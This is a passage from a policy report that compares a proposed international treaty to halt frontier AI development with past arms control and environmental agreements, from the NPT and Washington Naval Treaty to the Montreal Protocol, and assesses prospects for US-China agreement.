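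Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would mean and see a benefit in collective restraint. The nuclear powers took 22 years to get from Baruch's speech to the NPT, and came close to war in that time. Supporters of a halt do not think the world has that long to reach an agreement on AI.

### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

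In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said he feared that an American president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) counts nine in its yearbook: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty opened for signature. Of the treaty's non-nuclear members, only North Korea has built one, although several others have tried.

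Many countries started work on a bomb, or already had one, and then gave it up:

| Country | How far it got | What seems to have changed its course |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Design work in the 1950s and 1960s | Cost, opposition at home, and hope of American protection |
| South Korea | Early research, and a deal to buy a French plutonium plant | American threats to withdraw protection |
| Taiwan | Secret plutonium research | American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988 |
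| Argentina and Brazil | Enrichment plants outside full safeguards | Civilian governments that wanted to end the rivalry |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs | A smaller military threat, and the end of apartheid |
| Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | Soviet warheads left on their territory | American and Russian pressure, aid and security assurances |
| Libya | Enrichment equipment, mostly never assembled | Sanctions, a seized shipment, and a deal with the United States and Britain |

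The treaty was probably not the main reason in any of these cases, but it often gave governments a way to prove their decision. South Africa and the three former Soviet republics, for example, joined as non-nuclear states and let inspectors in.

Argentina and Brazil took a different route, closer to what the United States and China would need. In 1991, several years before either joined the NPT, they set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear plants. Rivals can therefore inspect each other without a superpower forcing them to, but these two had no bombs to give up and had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry.

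### How much the treaty caused

Kennedy's forecast is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because nobody knows how many countries would have built bombs without it. Some countries had American protection and less need for a bomb, while others found one too expensive or feared the reaction. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while it was still trying to buy the French plant. The deal ended only after Washington called its alliance with South Korea into question.

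Comparing members with non-members is also misleading, because countries that don't want a bomb are more likely to join. Suppose 90 out of 100 countries don't want a bomb and all of them join, while the other ten do want one and five of them join anyway. If the treaty has no effect, five of the 95 members will try to build a bomb, compared with all five non-members, so members will still be 19 times less likely to try.

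Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, used statistics on 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate what made a country more likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. External threats raised the likelihood, while a great-power protector and close ties to the world economy lowered it. Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, included membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in a similar analysis. They found that members were less likely to start a weapons programme, but that the treaty had not reduced proliferation across the international system.

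Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) dealt with the selection problem more directly in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

This is fairly good evidence that the treaty helped. It isn't conclusive, because a country's record on other treaties is an imperfect guide to its private interest in a bomb, and only a few dozen countries ever showed interest in one. The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from that of American pressure, because inspections helped Washington find out which governments to press, and the pressure gave governments a reason to take inspections seriously.

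An AI treaty would lack much of this help. South Korea depended on a stronger ally that could threaten to withdraw its protection, but the United States and China have no such ally. Both could press other countries to comply, but if either broke the treaty, it would have only the other to fear.

### Failures, and what each one changed

Iraq was a member of the treaty with safeguards in force when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that Iraq had only been drifting towards a nuclear weapons programme before the attack, and that the attack led it to start a determined, secret one. Inspectors kept visiting the declared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, while scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings nearby. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also rushed to make one bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel,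 but it lost the war before it could finish.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, described in the first section. But inspectors were able to uncover the programme only because the Security Council gave them sweeping powers in Iraq after its military defeat. The case is also a warning that sabotage and air strikes, which the halt draft and MAIM both rely on, can delay a project yet leave a government more determined to have the weapon and better at hiding the work.

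India exposed a weakness in the controls on nuclear supply. In 1974 it tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules for nuclear sales. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its main restriction, so India could buy reactors and fuel while keeping its bombs. The halt draft's coalition would refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. The Indian case suggests that members might waive that rule for an outsider that became a valuable partner.

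North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. Their samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. When the inspectors asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but broke down in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice a decade earlier. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

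Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, and such disputes are one reason he doubts that the NPT's exit clause is a good precedent. The dispute did not slow North Korea down. The inspectors had found their evidence about 14 years before the first test, which was early enough to act, but governments failed to agree on anything that would stop the programme for good. The parties have also never amended the exit clause. The halt draft addresses this case by requiring a departing state to give up its chips before it leaves.

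### Iran without inspectors

Iran still belonged to the NPT in November 2026 and had no known bomb, but inspectors could visit almost none of its nuclear sites. Iran has always said its programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment and accept extra inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

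On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. Both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, killed Iran's supreme leader and began a war that was still going on in early December. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not said what happened to the enriched uranium.

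According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the missing stock consisted of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as one significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November they had not seen this stock for 17 months.

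Inspectors have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. The IAEA now says it "does not know" exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

The IAEA (2026) told its Board in June that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites. Inspectors who lose track of material have to find it again and establish that none has gone elsewhere. The agency had halted all its fieldwork in Iran in February and had resumed it only at Bushehr, a power station that runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

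Iran and its opponents blame each other for this. Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again, but promised to resume meeting its safeguards obligations when conditions allowed. At the Board's 19 November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had called access "Iran's legal obligation" the month before, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

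Diplomacy came close to settling part of the problem. The Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a memorandum under which Iran would at least have diluted its enriched uranium, while the United States waived sanctions without permanently ending them. The ceasefire collapsed in July.

Some Iranian politicians want Iran to leave the treaty. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a proposal to do so in September. In Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), a senior member of parliament questioned what use the treaty was after the attacks. Press TV is a state broadcaster, and talk of leaving may be partly a bargaining tactic. In *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), from the Egyptian outlet Vetogate,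 another member said that Iran would stay, on instructions from senior officials. He himself thought Iran should withdraw only if it possesses a nuclear weapon, because announcing or even debating withdrawal beforehand could create further problems for the country. A state that followed this advice would use the treaty as cover until it had a weapon, so the three months' notice of withdrawal would come too late to warn other states.

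The strikes wrecked plants that Iran would need years to replace. But before the war, inspectors knew the size of Iran's uranium stock to a tenth of a kilogram, and now nobody outside Iran can be sure where it is. An attack on declared data centres could similarly leave outsiders unsure where a country's remaining chips are, if that country had chips elsewhere and expelled the inspectors.

The war might also discourage other countries from declaring their sites. Israel, which never joined the treaty, and the United States, one of its nuclear-weapon states, bombed facilities that Iran, a non-nuclear member, had placed under safeguards. In November Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it knew confidential. The halt draft would require each government to register the location of every large cluster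 of chips, and a government that feared an attack would see this register as a list of targets.

### The treaty in late 2026

The NPT's members meet every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks, the third in a row without an agreed final document. Its president called the failure "disastrous for this regime" (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The 2015 conference failed because of a dispute over the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia blocked agreement over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it occupied.

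This time the main obstacle was a sentence in the draft that said Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted that the text criticise Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president saw no consensus and never put the document to the conference. He then sought a purely procedural agreement on improving future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

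The treaty stays in force whether or not its members agree on a document, and it has 191 parties according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Members still praised it throughout the meeting, but Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds strong rhetorical support and weak follow-through. The next review is due in 2031. An AI treaty's limits would need frequent revision, so it could not rely on a body that agreed on nothing for over a decade.

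Interest in nuclear weapons is also growing among countries that have none. SIPRI's researchers told DW (2026) that more governments are relying on nuclear weapons for their defence, and named Finland and Sweden, whose policies have changed sharply since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and they joined NATO. Both have turned to nuclear-armed allies instead of building their own weapons, which fits Singh and Way's finding that such protection makes a country less likely to want its own.

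### Whether AI is enough like nuclear technology

Hatz searched academic databases and the web and found 43 works covering military strategy, international institutions, domestic safety rules and the early years of a new technology. They also include the main objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology.

The most common objection to the comparison is that AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one. Countries would therefore give up far more by limiting AI than by promising not to build bombs. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and the NPT allows reactors under inspection. That works because a power station's fuel is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. The same AI model may help to design both medicines and weapons, so negotiators would have more trouble separating what they permit from what they forbid.

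Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. This difference makes a treaty harder to negotiate, because firms with a lot to lose will lobby against it. It matters less once a treaty is in force, because governments already license private nuclear operators and there are few frontier AI companies to regulate.

Critics also say that AI is hard to monitor because it is software, it changes quickly, and chips give off no radiation for a detector to find. Baker, whose earlier study of nuclear arms control Hatz cites as a counterpoint, thinks the task could be made no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already handled, provided inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. This is plausible for large training runs, for the reasons given in the previous section. Sastry and colleagues, who favour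 controls on chips, concede that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear counterpart and could undermine those controls.

The remaining objection is that governments disagree about the danger from AI, whereas everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. Shared fear probably helped the NPT, as Finke argues, but it was not enough. Baruch presented his plan ten months after Hiroshima, and it failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would take the first risk. An AI disaster might likewise persuade governments that the danger is real without making them trust each other.

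Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing a rivalry precisely. Nuclear policies that would clearly fail for AI also show what to avoid. The comparison makes radical proposals for AI easier to discuss too, because great powers once seriously considered giving up their most powerful weapon to an international body.

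This is a better argument for studying nuclear history than for copying the NPT. The halt draft takes its inspections and supply controls from the nuclear regime, but they can be expected to work again only if the two cases are alike in the ways that made them work. Hatz acknowledges the limits of reasoning from a single history that nobody can rerun. She also suggests that AI may change so fast that while researchers are studying one period of nuclear history, another becomes more relevant.

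### Restraining the leaders

An AI treaty would also differ from the NPT in whom it binds, and this matters more than any of these differences in technology. The NPT let the five leading countries keep their nuclear weapons, so they had strong reason to support it, and they had enough power to make others comply. An AI treaty meant to prevent superintelligence would have to restrain the leaders in AI.

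Some proposals for AI follow the nuclear model. Hatz describes an "NPT+", proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, accept norms on its use and share the benefits with everyone else. Like the NPT, it risks dividing the world into countries that have the technology and countries that don't. The nuclear record suggests that the United States and China could enforce such an arrangement on smaller states and might both want to. The arrangement could keep dangerous models from terrorists, but would leave the two countries free to race each other.

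Article VI of the NPT obliges the recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. More than fifty years after the treaty took effect, SIPRI estimates that the world has 12,187 nuclear warheads, and finds that all nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025. At the 2026 review conference, the United States criticised China's nuclear build-up and accused it of a prohibited test in 2020, while China accused the United States, without naming it, of exaggerating threats to justify modernising its own arsenal. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers nevertheless worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Article VI sets no numerical limits and provides for no inspections, so its failure is only weak evidence against an agreement that had both. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several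 such agreements outside the NPT.

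## Agreements in which leading powers limited themselves

Half a century before those agreements, the leading naval powers limited their battleships, the strategic weapons of the day. Since then, governments have limited nuclear missiles, banned biological and chemical weapons, and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In each case, some of the states or companies with the most to lose accepted the limits, as the United States and China would have to under an AI treaty.

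### Battleships

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), Japan 315,000 tons, or 60 per cent as much, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924). With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a capital ship for ten years. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000.

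Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, argues that the treaty mostly ratified decisions governments had already made. Britain had been cutting its navy since 1919, Congress wanted a balanced budget, and Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, knew he could not afford the fleet he had planned. Costlow is sceptical of arms control, but his evidence suggests that fear of an arms race mattered too. When the Americans refused to allow Japan 70 per cent of their tonnage, naval officials in Tokyo advised Katō to accept less, because the alternative was a faster race that Japan could not win. Katō told colleagues that a weaker country gained by keeping stronger ones "tied down" to a ratio. According to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*, American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions and knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

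If China expected to lose an open race, it could follow Katō's reasoning and accept an AI treaty that preserved the American lead in chips. The financial motive would be much weaker than it was for naval limits. Governments paid for battleships and saved money as soon as they stopped building them, whereas private companies pay for most frontier AI in the hope of profit.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors. Each government told the others the size of every new capital ship and when work on it began and ended. This was enough for battleships, which take years to build in shipyards that outsiders can watch. But the powers then competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan designed its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships, and the powers did not agree to limit their cruiser fleets until a second treaty in 1930. A limit on training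 computation could similarly push AI developers towards better algorithms, which inspectors would find harder to monitor.

Japan's navy always resented the ratio. Costlow quotes a senior officer who shouted, in tears, that war with America had started on the day Japan accepted it. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were sure they would win any naval race. The Los Angeles Times greeted the news with "So now for a naval race!" Japan then built its Yamato-class battleships in secret. By the early 1940s they were the most powerful in the world, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

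Costlow also argues that the treaty helped bring on the Pacific war. Congress and the British government expected further limits, so they did not build even the ships the treaty allowed. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, which was a reason to attack soon. But the Depression had also held back naval budgets, and the limits had expired almost five years before Pearl Harbor. The more modest lesson is that a country that keeps a treaty in good faith can still be badly unprepared for its end.

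### Nuclear missiles and missile defences

In the 1960s both superpowers began building missiles that could shoot down other missiles. A country with a good enough shield might strike first and survive the weakened retaliation, so each side's shield gave the other a reason to build more offensive missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each side only two defended sites, and from 1974 only one, with 100 interceptors.

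*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds three aims in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: disarmament, stability and advantage. The advantage came from limiting Soviet defences in exchange for giving up American ones that Nixon might never have got, since Congress was reluctant to pay for a large shield. Because the treaty served all three aims, officials who disagreed about the purpose of arms control could all support it.

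Each side checked the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place where the treaty forbade one. The Soviet government denied the breach for six years. In 1989, after a change of leader, it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

Finke considers the ABM Treaty close to an AI agreement because it limited future technology as well as existing weapons. The limits on future technology were also the hardest to maintain. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed it to test new kinds of space-based defence, but several of the treaty's American negotiators denied this. The United States withdrew in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", a danger from countries that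 had never been parties to it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 by 1991, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Costlow points out that Reagan's approach had hardly changed since 1983, and credits the agreement to the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev. This fits Vaynman's finding that a new leader or unrest at home can make arms agreements between adversaries possible, and that states that once expected deceit may then risk one with intensive inspections.

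Those inspections went far beyond satellite monitoring. For 13 years American inspectors kept watch at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. This is a good precedent for posting inspectors permanently at a chip factory, but a weaker one for data centres, because the inspectors at Votkinsk only had to measure large objects leaving a building.

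In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and the five-year delay supports the complaint. But the United States had no easy remedy, since leaving the treaty also freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. By 2019 the United States also had another reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and was building many missiles of the banned type.

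Other treaties limited the long-range weapons themselves. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, and New START, signed in 2010, allowed 1,550 deployed warheads. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits such treaties with dramatic cuts. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly six times as many as in 2026. The treaties do not deserve all the credit, since the Cold War had ended and both sides also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons in 1991 without a treaty.

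New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and required an exchange of data every six months. The parties renewed it for five years in early 2021, days before it was due to expire. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and accused the United States of breaking the terms. The treaty could not be renewed again and lapsed on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, strategic nuclear weapons are now without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972.

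President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year after it expired, and President Trump said in October 2025 that this sounded "like a good idea", DW reported. Trump later turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His administration wants China included in any new agreement, which Beijing rejects. After the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he believed the United States was "in no hurry to abandon these limits", according to Fox News, but neither side can now inspect the other. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, has warned that Russia could load extra warheads onto its missiles faster than the United States could.

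Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but did not open negotiations on limits. An AI treaty would need the agreement of Trump and Xi, or their successors. The nuclear case suggests that two leading powers find it harder to limit themselves once a third is catching up. In AI, no third country is yet close to the United States and China, which is one reason to negotiate early.

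### Biological and chemical weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers had judged that these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give smaller countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The Biological Weapons Convention, which was opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans developing, making or stockpiling such weapons but has no inspectors.

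The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and began greatly expanding its own secret programme at about the same time. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines and at its height employed around 30,000 people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether to believe it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

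This is discouraging for anyone who relies on insiders to expose a covert AI project. The section on cheating used an invented 0.3 per cent chance a year that any one member would expose a project. If Biopreparat had an average of only 10,000 staff over the 16 years before Pasechnik defected, there was one such exposure in 160,000 person-years. That is a rate of about 0.0006 per cent a year, nearly 500 times lower. At that rate, a project with 1,000 members would have a 0.6 per cent chance of exposure in a year, rather than 95 per cent. One case cannot establish a rate, and the Soviet Union was unusually closed. Many employees also did not know what their work was for, but a secret AI project could divide up its work to keep its members similarly uninformed.

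Soviet scientists were told by their superiors that the Americans were also violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Some believed it until they toured American sites in 1991 and found no weapons programme. Inspections might have removed that excuse, but attempts to add them to the treaty failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol. American officials said the protocol would fail to catch determined cheats and would expose secrets about biological defence and commercial research.

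*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this dilemma is the main obstacle to arms control generally. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and often no level of monitoring does both. Proposals for AI try to avoid the dilemma with technology, such as sealed rooms in which machines repeat a computation without showing it to anyone. If these devices worked, they would remove an obstacle that biological weapons inspectors never overcame.

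The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, provides for inspections. Iraq had used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, which frightened many governments. The United States and Russia owned most of the world's chemical weapons, had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and faced a large bill for storing ageing shells. Al Ramiah and colleagues see a parallel with AI because many of the factories and ingredients used to make chemical weapons also have civilian uses.

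Inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site elsewhere, but by the mid-2020s none had done so. The halt draft borrows this procedure. Governments seem to have feared that a search would find nothing, or that the other country would demand an inspection in return.

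The worst breaches came from states that had declared their weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed many hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, kept some back, and used sarin again in 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the international team that had blamed Syria. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent, less than a year after inspectors had certified the destruction of Russia's declared stock. The convention survived because these attacks gave nobody a military advantage large enough to make other members rearm. A successful hidden AI project might give an advantage large enough to force other members of an AI treaty to build their own.

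### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited industrial chemicals rather than weapons, and the companies that made them had the most to lose. Scientists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted regulation for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the next year DuPont endorsed international limits.

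Good substitutes for CFCs did not yet exist for every use. Manufacturers had cut back their research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when limits looked likely again. DuPont could also expect to sell the replacements. An AI treaty might encourage work on safer kinds of AI, but it would offer the leading companies no comparable replacement for the product it took away. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they favoured a slower pace, though both doubted that an international agreement was feasible. DuPont's change of mind was more useful to negotiators because the company had another product to sell.

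The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members later tightened this to an almost complete phase-out. They can speed up cuts to chemicals the protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the change then binds all members without a new treaty. Negotiators could copy this procedure for a compute threshold in an AI treaty, although neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on AI.

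Members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their new equipment. China and India joined only after rich countries had agreed to the fund. When Russia said in the mid-1990s that it could not meet its deadline, other members helped pay to close its CFC factories rather than expel it. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and no country has withdrawn.

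Cheating on the protocol leaves traces in the air, whereas training an AI model releases nothing as distinctive. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and a later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on the factories responsible, and emissions fell. The researchers took most of their measurements thousands of kilometres from the source and needed nobody's permission to do so.

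### The same conditions for every case

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) examines past successes and failures and concludes that arms control depends on whether it is desirable and feasible. It is more desirable when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. The table compares the seven agreements and frontier AI on five conditions of this kind. The scores are rough judgements about the leading parties when they signed.

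| Agreement | In force | Modest military value | Visible compliance | Available substitutes | Rough parity | Shared scare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | No | Yes | Partly: cruisers and aircraft carriers | No: a fixed ratio | Partly: the cost of a race |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Partly: the defences worked poorly | Yes, by satellite | Yes: the threat of retaliation | Yes | Yes: nuclear war |
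| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Partly | Yes, with inspectors | Yes: missiles on ships and aircraft | Yes, in nuclear forces overall | Yes: nuclear war in Europe |
| New START | 2011–2026 | No | Yes, with inspectors | Partly: shorter-range weapons | Yes | Partly |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | Yes for the United States, no for the Soviet Union | No | Yes: nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly |
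| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Yes | Mostly | Yes: nuclear and conventional weapons | Yes | Yes: gas attacks in the 1980s |
| Montreal Protocol | Since 1989 | Yes: none | Yes, in the atmosphere | Yes, within a few years | Mattered little | Yes: the ozone hole |
| Frontier AI | None | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Frontier AI compares worst with these precedents on military value. Many strategists expect advanced AI to transform warfare, and some think superintelligence would decide wars. Leading powers have limited weapons they valued this highly, but the Washington treaty and New START capped numbers and left them with large forces. When they abolished a weapon, it was one they thought, or at least said, they could do without. A joint slowdown resembles the caps. The halt draft would let countries keep their existing models, much as the naval treaty let them keep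 old battleships during the building pause, but it would also forbid superintelligence outright, and no leading power has yet given up a weapon it expected to be decisive.

Compliance with an AI treaty would be only partly visible, because large data centres are hard to hide but the work inside them is easy to hide. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why compliance is harder to check when a technology has both civilian and military uses. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart. If the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, closer access exposes more secrets. AI has both problems. Battleships had neither, so governments could monitor limits on them by exchanging a few letters, whereas an AI treaty would need new monitoring devices.

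Advanced AI has partial substitutes, because existing models and specialised tools for work such as drug discovery would still provide many of the benefits of AI under a halt. These would meet the needs of hospitals and banks better than those of a military seeking a decisive lead. The superpowers could do without missile defences because they trusted their ability to retaliate. Nothing yet offers similar security for AI, unless threats of sabotage prove reliable.

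Chinese models are close to parity with American ones, about seven months behind by Finke's estimate, but the American lead in computing power is much larger. The naval treaty is evidence that a weaker country will sometimes accept a lower limit than its rivals, but resentment of the ratio helped to destroy the treaty. Equal limits would avoid that resentment, but the United States would have to give up more than it did in 1922, when Britain was already its equal at sea.

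Shared alarm about AI exists mainly among scientists. Leading researchers in both countries signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. No event has yet alarmed both governments the way the ozone hole or the Cuban missile crisis did.

Being able to check compliance mattered, but it did not decide how long the agreements lasted. All four agreements that ended did so openly. Japan gave notice, the United States withdrew from two treaties, and Washington and Moscow let New START expire. Cheating was a main reason only in the INF case, and the United States had detected it years before withdrawing. Inspections can keep a willing government honest and reassure its rival, but either government may still decide it no longer wants the treaty.

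### How far to trust the comparison

Seven cases are too few to establish which conditions matter. If someone scored seven agreements on five conditions by tossing a coin each time, any given condition would have about a 6 per cent chance of matching the outcome in at least six cases, and there would be about a 28 per cent chance that at least one of the five did. The scores above are also less independent of the outcomes than coin tosses would be, because anyone who scores a treaty today already knows how it ended.

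The choice of cases also makes arms control look more successful than it is. Coe and Vaynman call it exceedingly rare in history, and a list of signed treaties leaves out the weapons that rivals never agreed to limit. Some of those weapons may have met the same conditions as the ones they did limit. The Baruch Plan, for example, failed despite a shared scare. In 1899 several European powers promised not to use shells filled with poison gas, a weapon they found horrible and whose value was unproven. Their armies were using gas within a year of the start of war in 1914.

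The most serious difference is that none of these agreements restrained anything that could have settled a rivalry for good. A navy that cheated could gain a few thousand tons per ship, and the vast Soviet biological weapons programme gave the Soviet Union no lasting advantage. Other parties could discover a breach years late and still respond. If superintelligence gave its owner permanent dominance, rivals might have no chance to respond. These agreements are a better guide if AI advances in many small steps.

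## Whether Washington and Beijing want an agreement

Past limits on weapons lasted only while the leading powers wanted them. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had agreed to limit models, training runs or data centres.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the talks achieved so little because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its controls on chip exports. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did agree that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

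Writing in May 2026, the day before Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing, Singer thought the prospects for an agreement had improved. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic said the results were similar to his company's. American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Singer expected Chinese models to catch up soon. Each government would then have reason to fear misuse of the other's models, whichever country was ahead.

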